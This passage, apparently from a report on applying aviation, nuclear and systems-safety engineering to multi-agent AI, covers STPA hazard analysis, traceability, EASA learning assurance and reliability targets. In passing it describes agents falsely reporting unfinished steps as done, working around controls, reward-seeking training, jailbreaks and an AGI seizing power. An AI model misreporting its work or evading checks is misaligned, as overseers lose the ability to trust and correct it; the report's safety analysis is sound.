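- The controller gives a suitable command too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brakes might engage only after the aircraft has used up much of the runway.
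- The controller stops a continuous command too soon or continues it for too long. The brakes might release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

According to Leveson and Thomas, it can be proved that there are only four kinds of unsafe control action. Each unsafe control action also gives a constraint on the controller. For example, the automatic brakes must not engage during a normal take-off.

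The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could come about and how a correct command could fail to take effect. For example, the brake computer might stop braking because the wheel speed reads zero, which normally happens only when the aircraft has stopped. But the reading can also fall to zero briefly while the anti-skid system is working. The aircraft would then be rolling down the runway with no brakes, even though the sensor was accurate and the computer was following its program.

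Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and more, in less time and for less money. This record is encouraging but not fully independent, because they teach the method and cite presentations at their own university's workshops as evidence.

### A worked example: deliveries to a hospital

Suppose a hospital, a wholesaler and a courier use agents to schedule deliveries of a medicine that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. The hospital's agent orders the medicine, the wholesaler's agent decides when to release it, and the courier's agent assigns the vans. The three companies have a contract, so this is a federated setting.

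The main loss is that a patient comes to harm because the medicine is missing or spoiled. A lesser one is the waste of a scarce medicine. Two hazards could lead to these losses:

- Shortage: the hospital has less of the medicine than it will use before the next delivery arrives.
- Spoilage: medicine that has been too warm is in the pharmacy, ready for use.

The companies can prevent both. They cannot control traffic or the number of emergency patients, so these factors fall outside the system boundary, although they may determine whether a shortage kills anyone.

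At the top of the control structure, managers from the three companies set the terms of the contract. Below them, each company has staff who can override its agent. The three agents come next, and none of them is in charge of the others. The hospital's agent places orders and puts arriving boxes into stock or quarantine. The wholesaler's agent releases boxes from the warehouse, and the courier's agent schedules and postpones vans. As feedback, the hospital's agent gets the pharmacy's stock count, the wholesaler's agent gets the warehouse's stock count, and the courier's agent gets the position and temperature of each van. The agents also send one another orders, dispatch notices and arrival times.

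The diagram already shows two gaps. The courier's agent can postpone a delivery but has no data on how much medicine the hospital has left, and the hospital's agent can quarantine a box but has no data on how warm it has been.

In the first unsafe control action, the courier's agent postpones a delivery when the pharmacy will run out before the new arrival time. Say the hospital's agent orders when 12 hours' supply remains. The contract allows the wholesaler up to 6 hours to release the medicine and the courier up to 8 hours to deliver it. These steps normally take 3 and 4 hours, so the medicine arrives with 5 hours to spare. On a busy day, the wholesaler takes the full 6 hours, and the courier's agent postpones the trip so that it can fill a van, and delivery takes the full 8. The medicine arrives after 14 hours, two hours after the pharmacy runs out.

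An engineer who checked each company for failures would find none, because nobody was late. The resulting constraint is that the courier's agent must not postpone a delivery past the time when the pharmacy will run out. The agent can obey it only if the order includes that time. The managers also need to keep the total permitted delay shorter than the time the remaining supply will last, for instance by having the hospital's agent order when 16 hours' supply is left. As a backup, the hospital's agent must warn a pharmacist of a likely shortage early enough for the pharmacist to borrow medicine from another hospital.

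The second unsafe control action is that the hospital's agent does not quarantine a box that has been above 8 °C. Suppose a van's cooler runs only while the engine is on, and the courier's rules tell drivers to switch off the engine while they wait to unload. On a hot day, the box warms above 8 °C. The courier's agent records this and sends the record to the wholesaler, who is the courier's customer. The hospital's agent receives only a notice that the delivery is complete, so it puts the box into stock.

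The constraint here requires the hospital's agent to quarantine every box until it has a full record showing that the box stayed within the permitted temperature range. This could cause a shortage if a record is late and the pharmacy needs the medicine at once, so the companies have to repeat the analysis with the rule in place, much as engineers do after adding a fire-suppression system to an aircraft. The companies might decide to let a pharmacist inspect and release a box.

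### What the methods have found in AI systems

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) made the fullest attempt so far to apply such methods to an AI company. They examined a generic AI developer whose coding agents can change the company's own code and infrastructure. They had no access to any company, so they reconstructed the control structure from current law and from safety policies and risk reports published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their model has fifteen controllers: five AI systems, four security mechanisms, and six people or teams.

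One of their three methods was System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, a relative of STPA that engineers use to check whether a planned control structure is complete. It produced about 50 items in a 21-row model, and three patterns stood out:

- Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out. These included incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict an AI system.
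- For four controls on what agents may do, the public documents did not identify who writes and updates the rules that the controls enforce.
- The documents named someone who could widen the use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with matching authority to narrow it.

These are gaps in what the companies have published. The companies may well have people in these roles whom they haven't named publicly, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge.

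The team used STPA and found hazards in the timing of control. In one, safety staff order an agent to stop after it has already produced something harmful. The order could come late because approval takes too long or because the warning is waiting in a queue. Nobody has made an error in either case, and testing the model alone would not reveal the delay.

Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to create a hazard. They note that one set of company policies governs how staff use, limit, review and monitor the agents, so if small exceptions to those policies accumulate, all four safeguards could weaken together. A new model could also make the monitoring outdated immediately, because staff had adjusted it to the old model. The method assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly,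 so it would not cover an agent that was working around the controls. The researchers have not confirmed that any of these problems occur in practice, and they used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, so they present their results as candidates to investigate.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a hazard and derives a rule that software can enforce. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why. Each tool works correctly, but using them together leaks the user's health information.

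Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA by asking what each affected person values and what losing it would mean. This led them to the rule that an email must not contain information private to anyone other than the recipient, unless the user agrees. A separate program would check every tool call before it ran, so the rule would not depend on the agent's judgement. The team tested the idea in a formal model, using a tool that tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. The tool quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none once they were added. The agent could still reschedule meetings with the rules in place.

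This is a stronger result than a long run of tests without a leak, but it applies to a model of one agent with three tools and depends on each piece of data having the right privacy label. Doshi and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are too broad for such precise rules, and that agents may be unsuitable for some high-stakes settings altogether.

Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, are more hopeful about critical systems. Aviation and medicine already depend on people, who make mistakes however well they are trained. Safety researchers distinguish the person approach, which blames and retrains the individual after an error, from the system approach, which changes the surroundings so that errors become rarer and do less harm. Bellay and colleagues argue that AI developers have relied too much on the equivalent of retraining.

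Bellay and colleagues look for counterparts in agents to twelve common causes of human error. Fatigue, for instance, corresponds to an agent having more information than it can process and losing track of earlier safety instructions. Like a person under pressure to report success, an agent may also carry out two steps of a five-step task and report all five as done. In STPA terms, that report is false feedback, and the next controller will act on it. The suggested remedies include narrower roles, restricted message formats, and separate agents that check plans for danger.

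This is a position paper with no experiments, and its comparison of agents with people has limits. Bellay and colleagues note that agents are often less stable than people, and that a small change in wording can greatly alter what they do. Copies of one model are also likely to share weak points, while two tired nurses will often make different mistakes. But the central idea is sound. The hospital example supports it, because the companies could remove the 14-hour delay by changing the contract and the order form, without making any agent more capable.

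### Showing that the interaction caused the failure

When a group of agents fails, the cause may still lie in one of them. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes four kinds of failure. An inherited failure would also happen with one agent. An amplified failure is possible with one agent, but interaction makes it more likely or more harmful. Some failures appear only when agents are combined, as with the hospital's 14-hour wait. Others, such as collusion, cannot be defined for a single agent.

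The distinction affects what a developer should do, because retraining an agent may fix an inherited failure but would not have helped the hospital. To tell an inherited failure from an amplified one, researchers can give the same task to a single agent and compare its results with the group's. If that comparison would not be meaningful, they can keep the group and change one relation within it, for example by cutting a line of communication.

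Researchers often leave these comparisons out. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate security. Of the 21 that tested for inherited or amplified failures, only six also ran a single agent for comparison. Thirty-six works tested failures that have no meaningful single-agent version, and 12 of those varied the relation in question. The remaining works show that a group of agents can fail under attack, but leave unclear whether the interaction caused the failure. Since the review covers deliberate attacks, the figures may differ for research on accidents.

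Yang and colleagues also found that group membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 works. In the other two, agents could create a limited number of new agents under a single administrator. So there is very little evidence about groups that agents run by strangers can join and leave.

### Analysts who disagree and systems that nobody owns

The results of STPA depend on the analyst's judgement. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts with the same sources would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which at least record the analyst's choices so that others can challenge them. That may be enough for a company that wants to find its own problems, but one that needs approval has a reason to draw the system boundary narrowly. The courier in the hospital example could analyse only its own vans and truthfully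 report that they always arrive within 8 hours. The approving authority would therefore have to review the choice of boundary as carefully as the analysis itself.

STPA also fits a chain of command better than a negotiation. The four kinds of unsafe control action apply to commands, but agents from different companies mostly exchange offers and information as equals. Analysts can include these messages in the diagram, and in the last step they consider them as possible causes of an unsafe action. That step relies more on imagination than the previous step does. Leveson and Thomas think confusing commands with feedback usually does little harm, because the same scenarios turn up later in the analysis. But with a large group of negotiating agents, analysts might not find most of the hazards until that last step.

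Open settings are harder still. If a patient's personal agent contacts a pharmacy's agent over the public web, no one has the authority to diagram the whole control structure or impose the constraints derived from it. If each developer includes in its analysis only what it can control, as Leveson and Thomas recommend, it will treat every agent but its own as part of the environment.

A developer can still learn something that way, because the definition of a hazard already includes worst-case conditions outside the boundary. The car rental company might have thought of ferries if it had asked where a parked car could move with its engine off. It would have been much harder to foresee that another company's anti-theft device would react to its own. Developers of agents in open settings face that kind of problem whenever someone releases a new agent.

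## Requirements: stating in advance what the agents must do

Hazard analysis gives engineers a list of constraints, such as the rule that a courier's agent must not postpone a delivery until after the pharmacy runs out. A constraint becomes a requirement once engineers state it precisely enough to check. In aviation, they must also show which code meets each requirement, which tests confirm it, and that every part of the software has a purpose. Engineers can show this for hand-written software but not for trained models, so aviation regulators have had to decide what other evidence to accept.

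### One requirement, from aircraft to code to test

For the most critical software, DO-178C requires four layers of description: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that engineers must be able to trace every system requirement down to code and test cases, and every piece of code back up to a system requirement.

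For altitude hold, which relies on two independent altitude measurements, engineers might write part of the specification like this:

- System requirement: the autopilot stops holding altitude and warns the crew if its two altitude readings disagree.
- High-level software requirement: the software disconnects altitude hold and sounds a warning when the readings differ by more than 100 feet for one second.
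- Low-level software requirement: the software compares the readings 20 times a second and counts how many differences in a row exceed 100 feet. Any smaller difference resets the count to zero. At a count of 20, the software disconnects.
- Source code: perhaps ten lines that compare, count and disconnect.
- Tests: a difference of 101 feet must cause a disconnection after 20 comparisons but not after 19. A difference of 99 feet must never cause one.

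Engineers write the tests from the requirements. If a programmer misread a requirement, a test written from the code would contain the same mistake and could miss it.

While the tests run, a tool measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code they exercise. At level A, this includes the separate conditions within a decision. For example, if the software disconnects only when altitude hold is on and the count has reached 20, engineers need a test where both conditions are true, one where only the first is false, and one where only the second is false.

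Suppose the tool finds that the branch that skips the comparison below 500 feet never ran. The engineers may have forgotten a test. Or the branch may have a good purpose, because readings are less dependable near the ground, but nobody wrote it down as a requirement. It may also be left over from an older aircraft and serve no purpose in this one, in which case the engineers must remove it. Zietsman notes that code without a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

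In 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute into its first flight because its guidance system had shut down. The guidance software included a function from Ariane 4 that served no purpose on the new rocket after lift-off. The function kept running, and the system shut down when a number became too large for the function to store.

### Why trained models break the chain

A neural network also runs on code, but its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model has billions of them, and engineers cannot trace a given requirement to the weights that implement it, or a given weight back to a requirement. *CoDANN II* (2021), a report by Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, and the Swiss company Daedalean, describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic" (quoted by Zietsman).

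Another difficulty is that language models usually generate each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. An agent may pass a test once and fail the identical test later, so engineers can only estimate how often it passes.

Structural coverage also loses its value, because the tool has no unused branches to report. Yet by DO-178C's logic, most of what a language model can do is extraneous, because no requirement calls for it. A travel-booking agent needs to compare flights, but its model can probably also write malware and suggest drug doses.

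Developers usually deal with this by limiting the agent's tools. That works less well in a group, because an agent that cannot run programs can still write one for an agent that can run it. A requirement on tools therefore has to cover what the agents can do together.

Zietsman proposes moving the requirement to the documents that instruct an agent, such as its system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model). These texts are fixed, so a reviewer can check whether they define success, state what the agent may refuse, explain how to verify the output, and give the conditions under which they expire. He reports that 37% of such documents fell below his quality threshold, though he also promotes the framework that sets it.

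The proposal would take little effort and could prevent some ordinary mistakes. In the example of the contractor's trip to Sydney, a reviewer might have noticed that the instructions didn't require a departure airport. Even if the instructions are complete, developers still need separate evidence that the agents follow them.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses what it calls "learning assurance" as a substitute for traceability. Because a model's behaviour comes from what it has learned, EASA asks for evidence about the data, the training and the results. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a guide to the opening chapters of EASA's latest guidance, compares this to checking that a student has studied the right material and can solve new problems, without examining the student's brain.

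For example, a company might want approval for a camera system that warns pilots about vehicles on the runway. In outline, it would have to:

1. Declare the operational domain, say daylight landings on paved runways with at least 5 kilometres' visibility. From this the company derives a more detailed domain for the model itself, the operational design domain, with ranges for brightness, viewing angle and dirt on the lens.
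2. Set requirements for the data. The pictures must represent the whole domain and have correct labels and a known origin. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as also requiring independence between the sets of data for training, validation and testing.
3. Train the model and check how it performs on pictures that it has not seen.
4. Install the model on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its results.
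5. Check the complete system against its original requirements.

Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements down one side and verification up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making a W.

The declared domain partly replaces traceability. An engineer can no longer trace an output to a requirement and the code that meets it, but can show that the output occurred under conditions the company had declared and tested. This is weaker evidence, because a wrong output can also occur inside the domain, and engineers will not find a forgotten line of code that explains it.

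EASA wants evidence that the domain has no gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes, then checking each for enough data and stable behaviour. With five parameters and ten intervals for each, there are 100,000 boxes. With twenty parameters there are 10²⁰, and testing them all at a rate of one per microsecond would take about three million years.

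Inputs are far harder to group by the response they require when they are in natural language. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different sequences of 100 words, and even if only a minute fraction make sense, nobody can sort them. Similar wording is not a reliable guide, because "Release the medicine" and "Do not release the medicine" are almost the same text but require opposite actions.

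*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that EASA also expects quantified limits on generalisation, the extent to which a model's performance carries over to new cases. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If engineers test a finished model on *n* fresh cases, its true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than √(ln 100 / (2*n*)), with 99% confidence. For 10,000 cases, that is about 1.5 percentage points, so a camera system that misses 1% of the vehicles in the test could miss up to about 2.5% in service.

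The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random, independent sample of the conditions in service. Engineers can try to collect such a sample for the camera, but in a group of agents, each agent's inputs include what the others write. If a supplier changes one agent's model, the other agents receive different messages, and the limits engineers calculated for them no longer apply, even though nobody has altered those agents.

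Robustness is a separate property, which means that small changes in the input should not cause large changes in the output. Since no finite set of tests can cover every small change, researchers have also looked for mathematical proofs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how researchers used a program called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Those networks take a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed, so engineers can state exactly what a safe output is. To prove similar properties of an agent that negotiates in English, they would first need a mathematical definition of a safe reply.

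Even for simple models, companies have a list of objectives but no agreed way to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify tools or processes, and it proposes some. EASA had earlier commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project, to identify concrete ways to comply. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still found uncertainty about how to certify airborne AI and machine learning systems with confidence.

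### EASA's levels, from background analysis to advanced automation

Besides criticality, EASA considers how much of the work people hand over to the AI. EASA (2026) described four levels to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains their subdivisions. The examples in the last column apply the levels to delivery agents.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
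|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | A program that tidies location data from vans |
| 1 | The AI improves what a person perceives (1A) or helps them choose (1B); the person decides | An agent proposes routes, and a dispatcher approves each one |
| 2 | The AI decides and acts, while a person oversees it and can override it. It may help with the person's goal (2A) or share a goal with them (2B) | An agent assigns vans while the dispatcher watches |
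| 3 | The AI has full authority. A person may step in when alerted (3A), or nobody may be involved (3B) | Agents run deliveries overnight with a dispatcher on call |

Most agents that carry out tasks with little supervision would belong at level 2 or 3. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects level 3B in 2050.

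The levels describe how an AI system relates to a human user, so they are hard to apply when the user is another agent. An agent that only recommends routes looks like level 1. If its recommendations go to a second agent that dispatches vans without asking anyone, the pair is making decisions, and an assessor should grade them together by how much of what they do a person can still see and stop.

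### What the draft rules would allow

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The rules cover levels 1 and 2. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they include both supervised learning, from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, from data without labels. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

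EASA told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be. By setting such a limit, EASA admits that learning assurance cannot yet replace traceability where failure would be worst. Under the same policy, electricity grid regulators would probably keep agents away from second-by-second balancing for now, however well the agents performed in tests.

The proposal also bars safety-related systems from learning while in service. Developers may train a new version offline and introduce it through a controlled change. This keeps the system in use identical to the one the authority assessed.

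A ban on changing the weights would not be enough to stop agents' behaviour from changing, because many agents keep notes and read them later. Agents that share files can change one another's behaviour in the same way. The rule would also have to cover memory, for instance by requiring that it be cleared after each task or by limiting what agents may store.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose decision-making people cannot understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical work, and that AI must meet the same standards as anything else on board. If regulators took that literally, they would exclude today's language models from such work.

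In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, which is guidance rather than binding law, and invited comments until 12 August. It extends the earlier guidance to level 3 AI, to symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and to reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from a score). Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents. The training examples come from the model's own attempts, so an assessor has no fixed set of labelled data to inspect. The requirements therefore have to apply to the training scenarios, and developers should also check the score, because the model learns whatever earns points.

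*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the new guidance covers large language models and would allow some off-the-shelf models, with careful evaluation and strict limits on criticality. EASA also proposes lowering the required assurance level by one grade when an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, unless failure would be catastrophic.

The guidance also includes a unit called the AI constituent. It may contain part of a component or a whole cluster of components, but engineers treat it from the outside as one ordinary item. A company that runs all its agents could try to define the group as one constituent, with one declared domain and one set of tests. That would suit a singular setting, because the tests would cover the messages between agents. In a federated setting, the companies would first have to agree on who applies for approval, and each would need evidence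 about agents it cannot inspect.

Manufacturers are still waiting for a detailed technical standard. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body, has been working since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground systems, to be published as both ED-324 and ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on how far the standard can cover reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027.

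According to Zietsman, engineers following the standard would show that the operational design domain is complete, whereas under DO-178C they show that the requirements are complete. They would also trace the origins of data and models instead of tracing code, and set statistical limits on performance instead of relying on the same input giving the same output.

The Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators leave it to a plant's licensee to fill the gaps in existing standards. The licensee could use learning assurance to fill one of these gaps. It could also put its strictest requirements on a conventional system alongside the AI. For an agent that advises control-room staff, a requirement that it has no connection to the reactor's controls is much easier to verify than one that its advice is always sound.

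### Achiam and Byrnes on writing specifications

All these methods depend on someone being able to describe the task and its conditions. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, has argued that AI developers should sit down and do so. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, replies to him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*

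Achiam argues from the record of other engineering professions, which make dangerous technology acceptably safe by following established practices. One of these is writing a detailed specification, which he pictures as hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for each area of application. He thinks people who worry about extinction from AI have made a serious mistake by rejecting such practices wholesale.

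Byrnes worked for several years at an engineering firm whose staff built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He doesn't claim to be an expert in such work, but he admires it. His case against specifications runs as follows:

1. Engineers who build highly reliable things know what the thing must do in every situation that matters. They know the conditions it will face, and they understand it well enough to predict their test results in numbers.
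2. The most valuable AGI would do things that nobody could describe beforehand. When Jeff Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, no one could have given him instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because such businesses did not exist.
3. So nobody can write a specification of what such an AGI should do in each situation.
4. Trial and error cannot make up for this. Once AGIs are spreading through the world and could seize power irreversibly, they will face conditions that no safe test can reproduce, and people may have no second chance.

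Byrnes still thinks AI developers need good engineering practice. The solar probe's sensor also had to work the first time it entered the Sun's atmosphere, and he thinks the practices behind it are the minimum for any such task. He suggests that a specification for AGI might concern its motives or disposition rather than its actions, but admits that he doesn't know how to write or test one. He adds that AI companies lack the ability, culture and time for this kind of engineering, and that they generally don't want to do it.

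The two men therefore agree that the engineering standard is a good one, but differ over whether developers can meet it by writing down behaviours. Achiam's proposal requires people to recognise errors, since otherwise they cannot measure an error rate. People can recognise a misread invoice, but even the owners of a business may not know for years whether entering a new line of business was a mistake.

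One reader replied to Byrnes that AI companies already write very long specifications for chatbots, on topics such as medical advice and biological weapons, and expand them as the models improve. This supports Achiam's view for current products. Another reader suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. He also pointed out that users could still trick every existing language model into breaking its rules.

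### Forbidding states instead of prescribing actions

Byrnes argues against replacing a specification of how an AGI should run a company with a list of what it must not do, such as break the law. He says that engineers don't know how to guarantee obedience to prohibitions either, and that a longer list would not help. An AGI that follows the letter of the list will find loopholes, and for one that follows the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages.

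The reply is strongest where the agent itself has to interpret and obey the list. Even there it goes too far, because someone with good intentions can still need detailed rules, just as a conscientious pharmacist needs to be told the safe storage temperatures of medicines.

It is weaker where something other than the agent enforces the prohibition. A commenter on Byrnes's post recommends STPA because it does not require engineers to specify everything a system does. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, engineers treat "outside during a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent. The calendar agent's privacy rule is similar, since a separate program would enforce it.

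A forbidden state works as a requirement only if a checking program can recognise it from the information the program has and can keep the agents out of it. The list of forbidden states must also cover the other routes to the same loss. For example, a bank can refuse any payment above an agent's spending limit, whatever the agent's motives, but the agent might borrow from someone else. Byrnes's loophole then reappears as a gap in the hazard analysis. Engineers can hope to close such gaps when the agents have few possible actions.

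### A narrow team and an open-ended one

The three agents that deliver medicine to a hospital are a narrow team. Their managers can declare an operational domain, such as a fixed list of medicines, ten vans and orders on a standard form, and have the agents call a pharmacist in any other situation. The managers can also state desired actions, such as including the run-out time in every order, and forbid states, such as having a box in stock without a full temperature record.

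Traceability also works for the group as a whole. The managers can trace the requirement that the pharmacy never runs out to limits for each agent, then add up those limits to check that they are sufficient. This would have exposed the 14-hour delay. Adding up the limits doesn't show whether the agents keep to them, so the managers still need tests or separate checks on each agent.

Achiam's approach suits this team, and Byrnes does not object to specifications for things like sensors and bridges. But agents that only fill in forms within fixed limits hardly need a language model, because ordinary scheduling software could do most of the work. The model is useful when a driver sends a message that nobody wrote a requirement for, such as one saying that a bridge has closed and offering to leave the box at a nearby clinic. The managers can still let the model interpret the message and propose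 a response, then have ordinary software reject any response that breaks the limits on time and temperature. Their requirements would cover what the agents may do, but not how the agents interpret messages.

Suppose the wholesaler also gives a second group of agents a budget and tells them to find new ways to make money. These agents can build websites, negotiate with strangers and create more agents. Nobody can list the right actions, for the reason Byrnes gives, and the operational domain would be most of the economy. Some prohibitions would still work. The bank can enforce the budget, the warehouse system can withhold medicine, and the computer system can block new agents that no manager has approved.

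Other prohibitions would be much harder to enforce. No program can reliably recognise a misleading offer to a supplier, or determine from a single price whether it harms competition. In the German petrol market, researchers needed years of data from many stations to find signs of harm.

A group can also get around a prohibition without any agent looking for a loophole. One agent might hold delivery addresses without names, while another buys a public list of names and addresses. If a third agent combines the two to send targeted advertisements, it reveals who takes which medicine, even though no agent opened a patient's record. Byrnes's conclusion therefore applies to this team even if its agents are far less capable than the AGI he has in mind.

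EASA's guidance has a similar limit. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* quotes it as covering only AI for specific jobs in defined contexts, with AGI outside "what can presently be certified". Under rules like these, the wholesaler could apply for approval of its delivery agents. It could not do the same for the money-making agents, because it could not state what they are for and where they will work, which is the first step.

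## Numerical safety targets and what testing can show

After engineers write the requirements for a system, they still have to decide how often it may fail to meet them. Regulators and standards bodies in aviation, nuclear power and general industry have set numerical limits. For the worst failures, the permitted rates are so low that no practical test can show that a system meets them.

### Targets in three industries

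The FAA limits the average rate of failures over all the hours that an aircraft type will fly, with stricter limits for more severe failures. A major failure may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one about once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. The last limit is meant to make catastrophic failures so rare that nobody expects one during the service life of the whole fleet.

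The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the origin of the one-in-a-billion target. System failures should cause fewer than one accident in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may account for only a hundredth of that rate, or one accident in a billion flight hours.

The aviation target suits the size of an aircraft fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) puts the chance of even one catastrophic failure at about 10% for 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Those aircraft would fly roughly 100 million hours in total, and a million household assistants running day and night would accumulate as many hours in about four days. If each assistant met the aviation target, the million together would still have almost nine catastrophic failures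 a year. Regulators would therefore need to set a target for the whole population of agents and use it to calculate a limit for each one.

Nuclear targets start from the risk to people living near a plant. The US regulator, the NRC, wants reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to their existing risk of sudden accidental death, and plant operation to add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. Since these risks are hard to calculate, the NRC also uses a simpler substitute for each. For cancer deaths, it uses core damage frequency, or how often an accident would severely damage the reactor's fuel. For sudden deaths, it uses large early release frequency, or how often radioactive material would escape before emergency measures could protect people nearby. Guidelines from the NRC (1997) set baselines of one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release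 in 100,000.

IEC 61508 has two sets of bands, depending on how often a protective function has to act.

| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failure when needed | Needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One in 10 million to 100 million hours |
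| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware faults. For software, they mostly follow the development methods that the standard recommends for each level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while acknowledging how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

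### How engineers calculate the frequency of rare accidents

Engineers can't run a reactor for 10,000 years to see whether its core melts, so they calculate how often a core would melt from events they can observe. The NRC describes their method, probabilistic risk assessment, as working out how accidents could happen, how likely each one is and how much harm would follow.

Analysts begin with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe or a power cut. They draw an event tree, which branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. They estimate a probability for each branch from component records, often using a fault tree. Then they multiply the probabilities along each path and add the results for the paths that end in core damage.

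Suppose a nuclear plant loses grid power once in 20 years on average, and two diesel generators must then start. Each fails to start 2 times in 100. If they failed independently, both would fail 4 times in 10,000. But contaminated fuel could stop both, so analysts add 6 in 10,000 for common causes, bringing the total to 1 in 1,000. If staff then have a 1 in 10 chance of failing to restore power before the batteries run down, this path leads to core damage 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 times a year, or once in 200,000 years.

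Engineers can check each of these figures against tests or operating records, although they could never observe the final one directly. Its accuracy depends on how well they have identified the paths and shared causes.

The method has been useful even apart from the total risk figures it produces. According to the NRC, the first full assessment of nuclear plants, in 1975, showed that a small pipe break could matter more than the large one that plants were designed to survive. It also drew attention to human error and to backups that fail together.

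After the Fukushima accident in 2011, critics said that real accidents had been far more frequent than the assessments implied. Five reactors had suffered core damage at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 14,500 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 2,900 reactor-years. The NRC replied that this count treats all reactors as interchangeable, when they differ in design and location and operators have improved them over time. It added that an assessment is not a prediction. These are fair points, but they also mean that the accident record can hardly confirm or refute an assessment.

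### What a run without failures can show

The simplest alternative is to run the system many times and count failures. Suppose that it fails on a proportion *p* of tasks and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, engineers set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

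For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run of length *n* would occur less than one time in 20, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

To show that agents fail on no more than one task in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total. Either number of trials is realistic for agents that answer customers' questions.

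To show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, the company needs three billion hours of testing without a failure. Ten thousand agents running in parallel would each have to work for 300,000 hours, or about 34 years. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model may behave differently, so the count would have to start again long before the test was over.

The calculation also assumes that the checker catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. If the checker is a language model with the same blind spot as the agents, it may catch none of the failures that matter, and the trials then put no bound on how often those failures occur.

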